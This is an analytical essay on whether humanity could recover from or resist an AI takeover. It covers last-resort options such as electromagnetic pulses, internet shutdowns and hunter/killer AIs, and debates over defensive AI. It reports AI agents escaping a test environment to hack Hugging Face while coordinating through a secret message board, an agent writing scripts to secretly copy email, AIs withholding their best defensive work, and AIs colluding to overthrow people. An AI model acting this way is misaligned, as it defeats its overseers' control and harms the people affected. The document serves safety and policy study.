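Ryan Greenblatt discusses the separate question of how many people a successful takeover would kill in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. An AI might kill large numbers of people to make victory more likely or to keep power afterwards. Its industry might also kill people by default as it grew, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials and energy. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many people, even if humans won in the end. Greenblatt writes that weighing these considerations ultimately means making some guesses.

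Expected deaths are a poor guide to the chance of recovery. If an AI were certain to kill half of humanity, about 4 billion people would remain. If it were equally likely to kill everyone or no one, the expected toll would be the same, but half the time nobody would be left to recover. Estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, have a similar problem because, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some people use the term to mean literal extinction and others include more.

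Permanent AI rule would be an existential catastrophe however many people survived, for the same reason as Greaves's world dictatorship, unless the AI happened to use its power for ends that were nearly as good. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanently losing control of it, and adds that "most people could die" if that happened, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He thus treats the deaths as a possible result of a loss of control that is already permanent.

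### Three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) also considers three ways to fight back that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, quickly and with global reach. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and that it threatens both human well-being and the survival of the US government. He excludes both local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and efforts to deter or bargain with the AI.

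The most violent option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground releases a burst of energy that causes voltage surges in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long and could permanently damage small components attached to it. If enough of the AI's hardware failed, the AI would be destroyed or badly weakened.

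Nobody knows how many electronic devices the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would disable. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the field inside to about a tenth, and large computing facilities often use materials that would protect their contents. Using a more powerful warhead wouldn't help much, because the strength of the pulse levels off as warheads get more powerful. Each explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with enough time between them for the atmosphere to recover.

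The damage to people would be much more certain. The pulses could wreck power grids and communications, which people would need to keep fighting. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover first. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that authorities who can identify a target would probably do better to cut its power.

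Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage. It would aim to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating the copies it already had. Vermeer examines three ways of doing this:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The United States would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
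- **The address system.** Twelve organisations run the servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in US territory. But other computers keep copies of this information, so most lookups would go on working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numbers directly.
- **Cables and exchanges.** Crews could disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned undersea cables, however, as well as satellites and private links, and Vermeer thinks cutting all of them in time would be impossible.

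Any of these would also interrupt payments, emergency services and the control systems of essential industries. None would remove the AI, so people would still have to find it on every computer it had reached, and they would have to organise the search without the internet.

The third option is to fight the AI with more limited AI tools. What Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, and they would do less harm to everyone else, but he stresses that they are highly speculative. The hunter/killer AI would have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power from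 many defended machines.

An AI used to hunt down a rogue AI might not be able to win under the constraints needed to keep it under human control. Without those constraints, it might go rogue too. If people built in a switch to turn it off afterwards, the first rogue AI could use that switch to defeat it.

Vermeer suggests starting with the tools, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and using an electromagnetic pulse only if all else fails. These measures could interfere with each other. A shutdown would make it harder for the hunter program to reach infected computers, and a pulse might destroy the data centres that give the program its advantage. Planners would have to decide beforehand which computers should stay connected and protected.

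Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. He also concludes that governments should coordinate in advance, to allow local and national responses that none of them could organise during a crisis. His analysis is preliminary and covers only sudden action by one country. It is strong evidence that the United States could not count on rescuing the world alone, but weaker evidence about what many prepared governments could do together.

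### Who is attacking?

People can only remove an AI if they know that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, called Robot Insurgency, that explored this problem. In each of four runs, participants played the president's most senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The agents controlled robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Participants had to work out what the attack meant for the United States, discuss the options and recommend a course of action.

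It is hard to work out who is behind an attack of this kind. If Chinese hackers were responsible, the United States might threaten to retaliate. If a rogue AI were responsible, the United States would need China's help to find and disconnect the computers on Chinese territory. Threatening the wrong party could ruin that cooperation, and an AI that understood this would have a reason to make its attack look like the work of a rival state.

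A separate set of RAND games suggests that identifying an attacker is slow even when the attacker is human. In seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026, China used disinformation to exploit American anger about AI before launching physical attacks. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, players struggled to identify the source and agree on a response in time to be useful. Such games can reveal confusion over who should decide what, but the designers choose the clues and the speed of events, so the games cannot measure how long it would take to identify a real attacker.

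The best real-world evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

| July 2026 | What happened |
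|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromise Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and OpenAI gets in touch to ask about it |
| 19 | OpenAI finds suspicious activity on its own systems and begins to revoke the agents' access |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and realises that the two incidents are the same |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

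Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew who was responsible, as The Record notes. It ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese model whose weights are publicly available, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to realise that its own agents had carried it out.

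This case is encouraging about containment. A company can throw an intruder out of its own computers without knowing where it came from, and a freely available AI helped the defenders, as Buterin would hope. But Hugging Face could not reach the computers running the agents. Only OpenAI could shut the agents down at the source, and it took longer than Hugging Face to notice that anything was wrong.

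OpenAI might have noticed the incident sooner with the safeguards it uses on released products, which it writes would have flagged the incident as unsafe (OpenAI, 2026). Its plans include monitoring its research systems more closely and making its incident response more centralised. If these measures work, the nine days may reflect one company's habits more than the difficulty of detection.

A rogue AI trying to survive would probably be harder to catch than these agents. OpenAI says the agents' actions were a by-product of trying to solve a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The agents also ran largely on hardware owned by a company willing to stop them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more alarming account. He said OpenAI had lost control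 of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to the agents, according to the Hindustan Times.

Independent evidence covers only part of the episode. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. Information about what OpenAI noticed and did in the following week, which matters most for recovery, therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

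OpenAI disclosed a later incident in which one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that training meant to make models resist manipulation caused this. If developers cannot explain a small failure they caught, they may also struggle to tell whether they have removed the cause of a larger one.

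### Sturdy infrastructure also keeps an AI running

Many of the obstacles that Vermeer describes exist because engineers built infrastructure to withstand disruption. The internet has spare routes so that traffic can get around a broken cable, and data centres have thick walls and emergency power so that a storm doesn't stop them. Most resilience plans would add more of these protections, and each one would make it harder to cut off an AI that was using the same equipment.

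RAND's own publications have conflicting aims. Vermeer looks for ways to disrupt the infrastructure that a rogue AI would depend on, while Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, much as Mazarr does. It is hard to build a data centre that can withstand a Chinese attack but is still easy to disable if its owners lose control of it.

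The conflict hardly arises for equipment an AI has little use for, such as hand-operated pumps, paper medical records or a hospital's backup generator. But a backup generator at a data centre would keep any AI there running, and an AI can use extra internet cables as well as anyone else can.

Being able to live without the internet would also make people more willing to switch it off. Vermeer writes that a shutdown without preparation would do massive economic harm, and officials who expected such harm would hesitate. Suppose that a takeover would do 1,000 units of damage, that a shutdown would have a 50% chance of stopping it, and that the shutdown would do 100 units of damage. Shutting down would be worthwhile only if the chance that a takeover is under way exceeds 100 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 20%. If hospitals, shops and power stations had prepared to work offline, and the damage from a shutdown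 fell to 20 units, that threshold would fall to 4%.

These numbers are invented, and an existential catastrophe would be far more than ten times as bad as a shutdown, but the pattern would hold with larger numbers. Less disruptive shutdowns let people act on weaker evidence, which helps when evidence arrives as slowly as it did in July 2026. Operators would normally practise restarting a grid from nothing to prepare for storms and cyberattacks, but this practice has the same benefit, because it makes cutting the power to an AI less frightening.

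Officials who acted every time the chance reached 4% would be responding to a false alarm about 24 times in 25, and people might stop cooperating after the second or third shutdown. It would make sense to try smaller steps first, such as disconnecting one company's data centres.

A quick way to disconnect the internet would also be a target. Vermeer says cutting the physical links reliably would require major changes to the network. If engineers built a switch to do this, a hostile state could use it to paralyse a rival, and an AI might use it to cut people off from each other while keeping its own private connections. Switches operated by hand at many separate sites would be harder to hijack but slower to use.

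### From one data centre to the whole world

How hard removal would be depends on where the AI is running and what it can do for itself.

| Where the AI runs | How people could remove it | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's computers, which people still control | Stop the program, revoke its access, cut the power | Nobody notices in time, or staff side with the AI |
| Hijacked computers in many countries | A coordinated clean-up with AI tools, and partial internet shutdowns | Hidden copies, or governments that won't cooperate |
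| Its own data centres, power stations and robots | Military attack, perhaps including electromagnetic pulses | The AI defends itself and repairs damage faster than people can cause it |

July's incident belongs mostly in the first row, which is why ordinary measures were enough. The second row is closer to what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about in September 2026. He said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) discusses his warning alongside the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at a level that could enable a loss of control.

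The number of copies would matter a great deal in the second row. If a clean-up had a 99.9% chance of finding each copy of an AI, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all would be about 99% with 10 copies, 37% with 1,000, and less than 1 in 20,000 with 10,000. The same arithmetic made it likely that some of Rodriguez's scattered groups of survivors would live through a collapse, but here it favours the AI.

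Missing a copy of the AI need not be a disaster. A large model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run well, so a copy on a home computer's disk may be unable to do anything. Defenders might get further by controlling the few thousand places with enough processing power than by hunting for every file. That would become harder if models needed less hardware or if the AI could buy access under false names. Preventing other people from obtaining the weights would also help. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments improve the security of model weights.

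An AI's ability can matter as much as how far it has spread. Several of Vermeer's objections assume an AI clever enough to find new routes through a broken network or do without website names. A less capable AI might be unable to do either, so it could be stopped by a shutdown that would fail against a superintelligence. But a less capable AI is also easier to stop by less drastic means. The last resorts would matter most against an AI between these extremes, which has spread too far for its developer to switch off but still needs power stations and supply chains that people run.

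People might have other ways to fight back at that stage, such as refusing to maintain the AI's equipment. But the AI could pay or threaten them to keep working, and a strike would require many people to trust each other while the AI might be reading their messages. Strikes would also become less effective as robots took over more of the work. Once an AI could mine, build and repair everything it needed, the persistence argument would apply in full, and no published plan offers much hope of removing such an AI.

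### What governments could find out beforehand

Governments could test parts of the response to a takeover, although nobody can rehearse the takeover itself. A company could secretly start an agent with restricted abilities on its research systems and measure how long its security staff took to find it and trace it to its source. If several companies could do this within an hour, July's nine days would look like an avoidable mistake. If they still needed days after improving their monitoring, an AI that was trying to hide would probably take even longer to find.

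Researchers could also release a harmless agent in a sealed network, let it copy itself, and send in a prototype of Vermeer's hunter. They would count the remaining copies and check whether the hunter stopped when ordered. Success would show only that the hunter works against agents about as capable as the one tested, so researchers would need to repeat the test as agents and the hunter improved.

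A region that tested running its water and power by hand could also go without the internet for a day to find out which other services fail. RAND's *Infinite Potential* synthesis of 26 games, held between June 2025 and February 2026, lists the preparations, decisions and playbooks that participants thought they would need in an emergency. A drill could show which of these work.

Vermeer sees no practical way to learn what an electromagnetic pulse would do to real data centres without setting one off. Tests on today's systems also cannot show how a much more capable AI would respond. The amount of a data centre's upkeep that machines can do without people may be the most informative thing to watch. As long as technicians still have to replace failed parts and bring in fuel, an AI that takes power will need them.

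## Whether defences could be ready in time, and who would build them

Once robots can do those technicians' work, people lose this hold over an AI, so defences against a takeover would have to be in place before then. Building them quickly would probably require AI's help, and the most capable AI available might be the one people need protection from. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* set off an argument about this in July 2025, when Kokotajlo reposted it on the forum LessWrong and commented on it passage by passage.

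### The argument over Buterin's essay

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, and that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures fast enough. But he argues that no such rival would exist, because he expects the developer of the AI in the scenario to have merged with its competitors or driven them out of business with better products by the time the AI attacks.

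Any rival that survived would probably be too far behind. Kokotajlo thinks that while AI is rapidly improving itself, even a six-month lead is probably too big, because the stronger AI could find an attack the weaker one had not thought of, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need an AI that people could trust, and he expects the work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months, which on his estimates would leave it too far behind to help.

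He adds that a country could survive the first attack and still lose. France might protect its power grid from superhuman hackers, but it would then face an army of robots built in the world's two largest economies.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that in the scenario AIs would develop all the defensive technology, and all the best AIs would belong to one coalition. If virus sensors stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent them or could design them badly. More companies might not help, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data, which might give the AIs similar flaws. Like the critics of RAND's extinction report, Demski also doubted that examining an AI's possible weapons one by one proves much.

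Tom Davidson, who researches how fast AI could advance, asked whether an AI could hold back good work without anyone noticing. A developer could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the developer could train it to stop. Davidson acknowledged that a company was unlikely to go to this much trouble. The check also can't detect an AI withholding an idea that no human expert would have had, a limit he doesn't mention.

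Kokotajlo answered that an AI could run showy defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. He compared this to OpenAI, which could do more to promote good corporate governance. Much of the public doesn't want the company to gain unaccountable power, but few people treat its failure to do more as proof of bad intent, because they disagree about what it should be doing.

Lukas Finnveden, an AI safety researcher, replied that OpenAI would respond if the US government and most of civil society demanded a change, and that a company's entire staff would have that kind of power over its AIs. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining that the company's leaders trusted their AI and only a few junior employees were suspicious. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the people in charge would distrust their AI before they had proof against it.

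Davidson also questioned whether a six-month lead would be decisive. Filling buildings with sensors and filters takes years, but so does building the machines for a takeover by force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile AI needs 36 months to prepare its attack, and that a friendly AI starts six months later and needs 24 months to build its defences. The defences are ready after 30 months, six months before the attack. If better robots then make all construction four times faster, preparing the attack takes nine months and building the defences takes six. With the same six-month delay, the defences are ready at month 12, three months too late.

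Davidson's argument is strongest when construction is slow, so it is weaker in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where robots build factories very quickly. It also doesn't cover hacking or persuasion, which require little construction.

Finnveden thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make deals with people instead. One AI could expose the others in return for a reward, and people could use courts and contracts to make their offer believable. AIs planning to break the law would have less reason to trust each other's promises.

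Finnveden supported offering such deals but didn't expect them to be reliable. He thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He also thought people might be unable to tell which AI's accusations were true. Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that an AI with modest wants might accept a small share.

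Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, doubted more generally that societies build defences before they need them. If defensive AI naturally kept up with dangerous AI, he argued, there would already be an AI that could talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He added that even Covid-19 had not led to a shutdown of laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

### What Buterin's case needs

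Buterin's defences could work against a takeover only if several developers are close to the frontier, the leader's advantage is small, at least one capable AI is trustworthy, and people can defend themselves without relying on the strongest AI.

Several developers were near the frontier in 2025. According to a list of record-setting models compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI held the record at the start of that year, Google DeepMind took it on 31 March, and OpenAI regained it 16 days later. This is some evidence against a single dominant company, but Kokotajlo worries about a later period, when AI does most of the research and a small lead could grow quickly.

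The size of the lead is harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen tests of cyber ability and puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend. That is more than the six months that worried Kokotajlo, but the model's lead over its rivals may be smaller, because they can be ahead of the trend too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made an unusually large jump in cyber ability that month, according to tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

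Nobody can yet show that a superhuman AI is trustworthy. Lifland suggested in the LessWrong discussion that whether people can evaluate an AI's alignment by 2028 may matter more than whether a smaller company can build an aligned one. Without a reliable evaluation, a company that built an aligned AI might still not be able to convince anyone else to depend on it.

People can reduce their dependence by choosing defences they can test themselves. A laboratory can measure how many particles get through an air filter, no matter who designed it. One commenter imagined an AI inventing a filter that stops every virus except its own, but engineers could guard against that by using ordinary filters that trap particles by size. A new drug that strengthens the immune system would be much harder to check, because a hidden weakness might only appear when people were exposed to the pathogen it was designed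 to let through. This favours the simpler items on Buterin's list.

### Could a good AI stop a bad one?

Buterin prefers protecting potential victims to hunting down attackers. Kokotajlo replies that protecting them isn't always feasible, which is why societies catch murderers instead of giving everyone body armour. If people had to hunt down a rogue AI, they would presumably want a trustworthy AI to help.

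Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that good AIs would be enough to defend against bad ones. According to an AI-generated abstract of his essay, good AIs might fail because attacking is easier than defending, because people don't trust them enough to let them act, or because they lack resources. In some cases, the only adequate defence would be to prevent the bad AI from existing. Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems.

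That leaves drastic options. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, rely on a friendly AI that they cannot correct or switch off, or build an enormous defence system after an AI-related catastrophe. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to do any of these. An AI that nobody can correct could also become a threat itself, like Vermeer's hunter/killer program.

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) examine how attack and defence might work among many powerful AIs. They point out that a defensive AI has to obey the law, because the people who control it are liable for what it does, while a rogue AI can steal money and break into any computer it can reach.

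What a defensive AI is allowed to do depends on who runs it. A security company's AI can protect its clients' computers but may have few legal options for acting elsewhere. A police AI has wider powers, but only after someone has broken the law and only within its own country. An army's AI could act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. The owners of a dangerous AI might also refuse to let anyone stop it, either because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take over.

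In the Hugging Face incident, a mild version of the problem, the company had no control over the computers running the agents. Governments could agree on emergency powers in advance. Barten and Martin warn that loosening the rules for defensive AI could itself be dangerous. They also note that defenders have advantages, including money they can spend openly, public credibility and help from the authorities.

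Barten and Martin's most sweeping claim, which they call the "single domain theorem", is that if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, defences in all other domains are useless. This is true by definition, so its relevance depends on whether winning in any single domain would be enough. A pathogen that killed nearly everyone might be enough. Hacking alone probably isn't while AI still needs people to run power stations.

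They rate biology as strongly favouring attackers and computer security as moderately favouring them, but call these ratings speculative. Barten also said that AI had helped write about half of the post. One commenter, Seth Herd, thought such defences could help against roughly human-level AI but not against AI capable of truly superhuman planning. He expected them to provide months to years of extra safety.

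### How much warning people get

Defenders have a better chance against criminals and terrorists, because the most capable AI usually reaches companies and governments first. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval before everyone else gets the same capability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner begins her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* with the falling cost of matching a given level of AI ability. Governments can track the few enormous computing clusters that train the best models, but they can't permanently keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from everyone who wants it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch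 anyone who owns a large plot of land.

Toner would use the warning time to retrain the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models' abilities into defensive software, screen DNA orders, and stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen that time by delaying the release of models that anyone can download, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. She thought the warning time had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to being able to do this.

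A defence is ready in time if:

delay before starting + time to build < warning time + attacker's preparation time

Suppose governments take two months to react and eight to build a defence, while attackers get the capability after six months and need three more to use it. The defence is ready after ten months, one month after the attack. If governments had reacted at once, it would have been ready a month before the attack.

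Toner says that her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, and the formula helps to show why. A hostile AI at the frontier would have new abilities as soon as they exist, so the warning time would be zero. Its opponents could count only on the time it needs to prepare, and if they depend on a friendly AI that is six months behind, they would start another six months late. Toner is also pessimistic about misuse if several new dangers arrive within a few years, along with economic or political turmoil.

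The two dangers also seem to require opposite policies. If the best AI is far ahead of what the public can download, people have longer to prepare for terrorists. But if it is also far ahead of every other company's AI, nobody could resist it if it turned hostile. In principle, several companies could stay close together at the frontier while models as capable as theirs remain unavailable for download for a long time. That would fit Buterin's wish for a balance of power better than it would fit his support for spreading AI widely.

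### The gap in 2026

The best measurements of warning time concern hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-protected company.

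Other estimates are similar. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Across AI abilities in general, Epoch AI has found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

The gap may be longer for the most difficult attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI together tested an open model stronger than GLM-5.2 and found it far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the general gap by almost half, perhaps because open models do relatively worse on unpublished questions. However, AISI made no special effort to get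 the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Meanwhile, AI's cyber capabilities keep growing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. Lyptus Research later found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that open models were about 5.7 months behind frontier models, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. If task length kept doubling every 5.7 months, it would grow about eightyfold in three years, and a defence that took that long to build would face very different attackers from those its designers had in mind.

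### Giving defenders a head start

In 2026, AI companies gave defenders early access to their best hacking models, which partly answers Yudkowsky's doubt. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. An earlier public model had found 22 flaws in February, and Anthropic reports that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* claims that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

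Mozilla is an unusually favourable case for defence because it has skilled security staff and a product that updates itself. Governments were less prepared. In June, the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

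Defenders' head start can also be very short. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company can require registration for as long as it likes, but that doesn't restrict access to a rival's model that anyone can download.

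### Patches, vaccines and ventilation

Finding a software flaw and writing a patch is now faster than getting everyone to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the program before and after the patch, work out what the flaw was, and attack people who haven't updated. This used to require expertise that few people had. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them without human help. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 did the same for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

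Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. This protects them less if a cheap model can work out the flaw from the fix. Releasing many new patches may therefore make people who update quickly safer while putting everyone else at greater risk.

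Many organisations are slow to install security fixes even when the danger is well known. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw used by WannaCry in March 2017, two months before the attack, which still disrupted hospitals across England. Operators of factories and power stations often wait to install updates until a planned shutdown, which may come once a year. The software engineer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give defenders access to powerful models, are running out of time, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part.

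Vaccines take longer, and developers can't start on one for a new pathogen until it has been identified. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. It took until late 2021 for about half the world's population to receive a dose. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of having a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a pathogen.

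Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late for the fast outbreak in the earlier example, which reached a million new cases per round of infection in about 63 days. If cleaner air delayed that point to 170 days, the vaccine would be ready 70 days before it, though factories would still need time to produce enough doses.

Cleaner air depends on buildings, which people change slowly. In the European Union, owners make energy-saving renovations to only about 1% of buildings a year. In March 2021, the US Congress gave schools $122 billion that they could spend on ventilation, among other things, and let them take until September 2024 to commit the money. Portable filters are much faster because a school can plug one in the day it arrives, but factories would struggle to meet demand if every school ordered them at once.

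The table compares these times with a warning period of four to seven months. That figure comes from hacking tests, and AISI cautions against applying it to other abilities, so it is only a guess for the biological defences.

| Defence | Time to put in place | Against people using open models | Against a hostile leading AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates for browsers and phones | Days to weeks | In time for most users | In time only if people can check the fixes |
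| Updates for hospitals and power stations | Months to years | Often too late | Probably too late |
| Masks and portable air filters | Weeks to months, if factories can keep up | In time if people order them at the first warning | In time if people already have them |
| New ventilation in existing buildings | Years | Too late unless work has already begun | In time only if the attack also takes years |
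| Vaccine for a new pathogen | About 11 months in 2020 | Too late for a fast outbreak | Probably too late |

Defences that take a long time to build can still be ready in time if people start before they have a warning. Ventilation, vaccine factories and manual controls for power stations are useful against many threats, so nobody needs to wait for a particular model before paying for them. Updates can't fix a flaw until someone finds it, so it is worth shortening the time that hospitals and power companies take to install them.

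Buterin would reply that AI will speed up deployment too. That may be right for designing filters and running factories. But a better plan written by an AI won't necessarily speed up a hospital that delays an update because it can't switch off its scanners, or a government that takes a year to agree a budget.

### Results that would change the answer

The next open models will show whether the warning time is shrinking. Epoch AI estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview. If open models take more than a year to match Mythos Preview, many power companies will have had a planned shutdown in which to install fixes. If open models match it within a few months, only software that updates itself is likely to be ready.

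The lag between closed and open models needs to be measured separately for biology. Researchers could repeat Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with the best closed and open models of the same date, and again some months later with newer ones. If closed models clearly helped novices and open ones did not, the time open models took to catch up would show how long people have to stockpile masks and prepare vaccine factories.

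Davidson's proposal for catching an AI that withholds its best work could also be tested. A company could secretly train a model to leave out its strongest ideas for defence, then ask outside experts and other companies' models to find what was missing. If they usually succeeded, people could rely more on AI to design defences. If they usually failed, Demski's objection would be hard to answer, and the safest defences would be those that people can check without trusting any AI.

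## Losing control without a disaster

Air filters and software patches protect against attacks, but people could also lose control of their future without one. Companies might stop needing workers, and governments might stop needing taxpayers and soldiers. The power could stay on and the shops could stay full throughout, so nobody would have a reason to open a shelter or restart a grid.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way of getting it back. Both conditions could be met while people remained numerous and prosperous and their parliaments kept formal authority. The second condition leaves room for recovery measures, because a loss of influence isn't permanent if people can still reverse it.

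### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't work without people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies sell coffee to workers because workers earn wages, which companies pay because they need the labour.

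AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI did almost all mental work better and more cheaply, people might have no other work to move to. Each company would have to adopt AI or lose to a competitor that did. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI more necessary.

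Something similar could happen to culture. Ideas that badly harm their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could spread such ideas even without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment. In the absolute case, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live might disagree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that deciding which forms of influence matter involves value judgements.

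### A state that doesn't need its citizens

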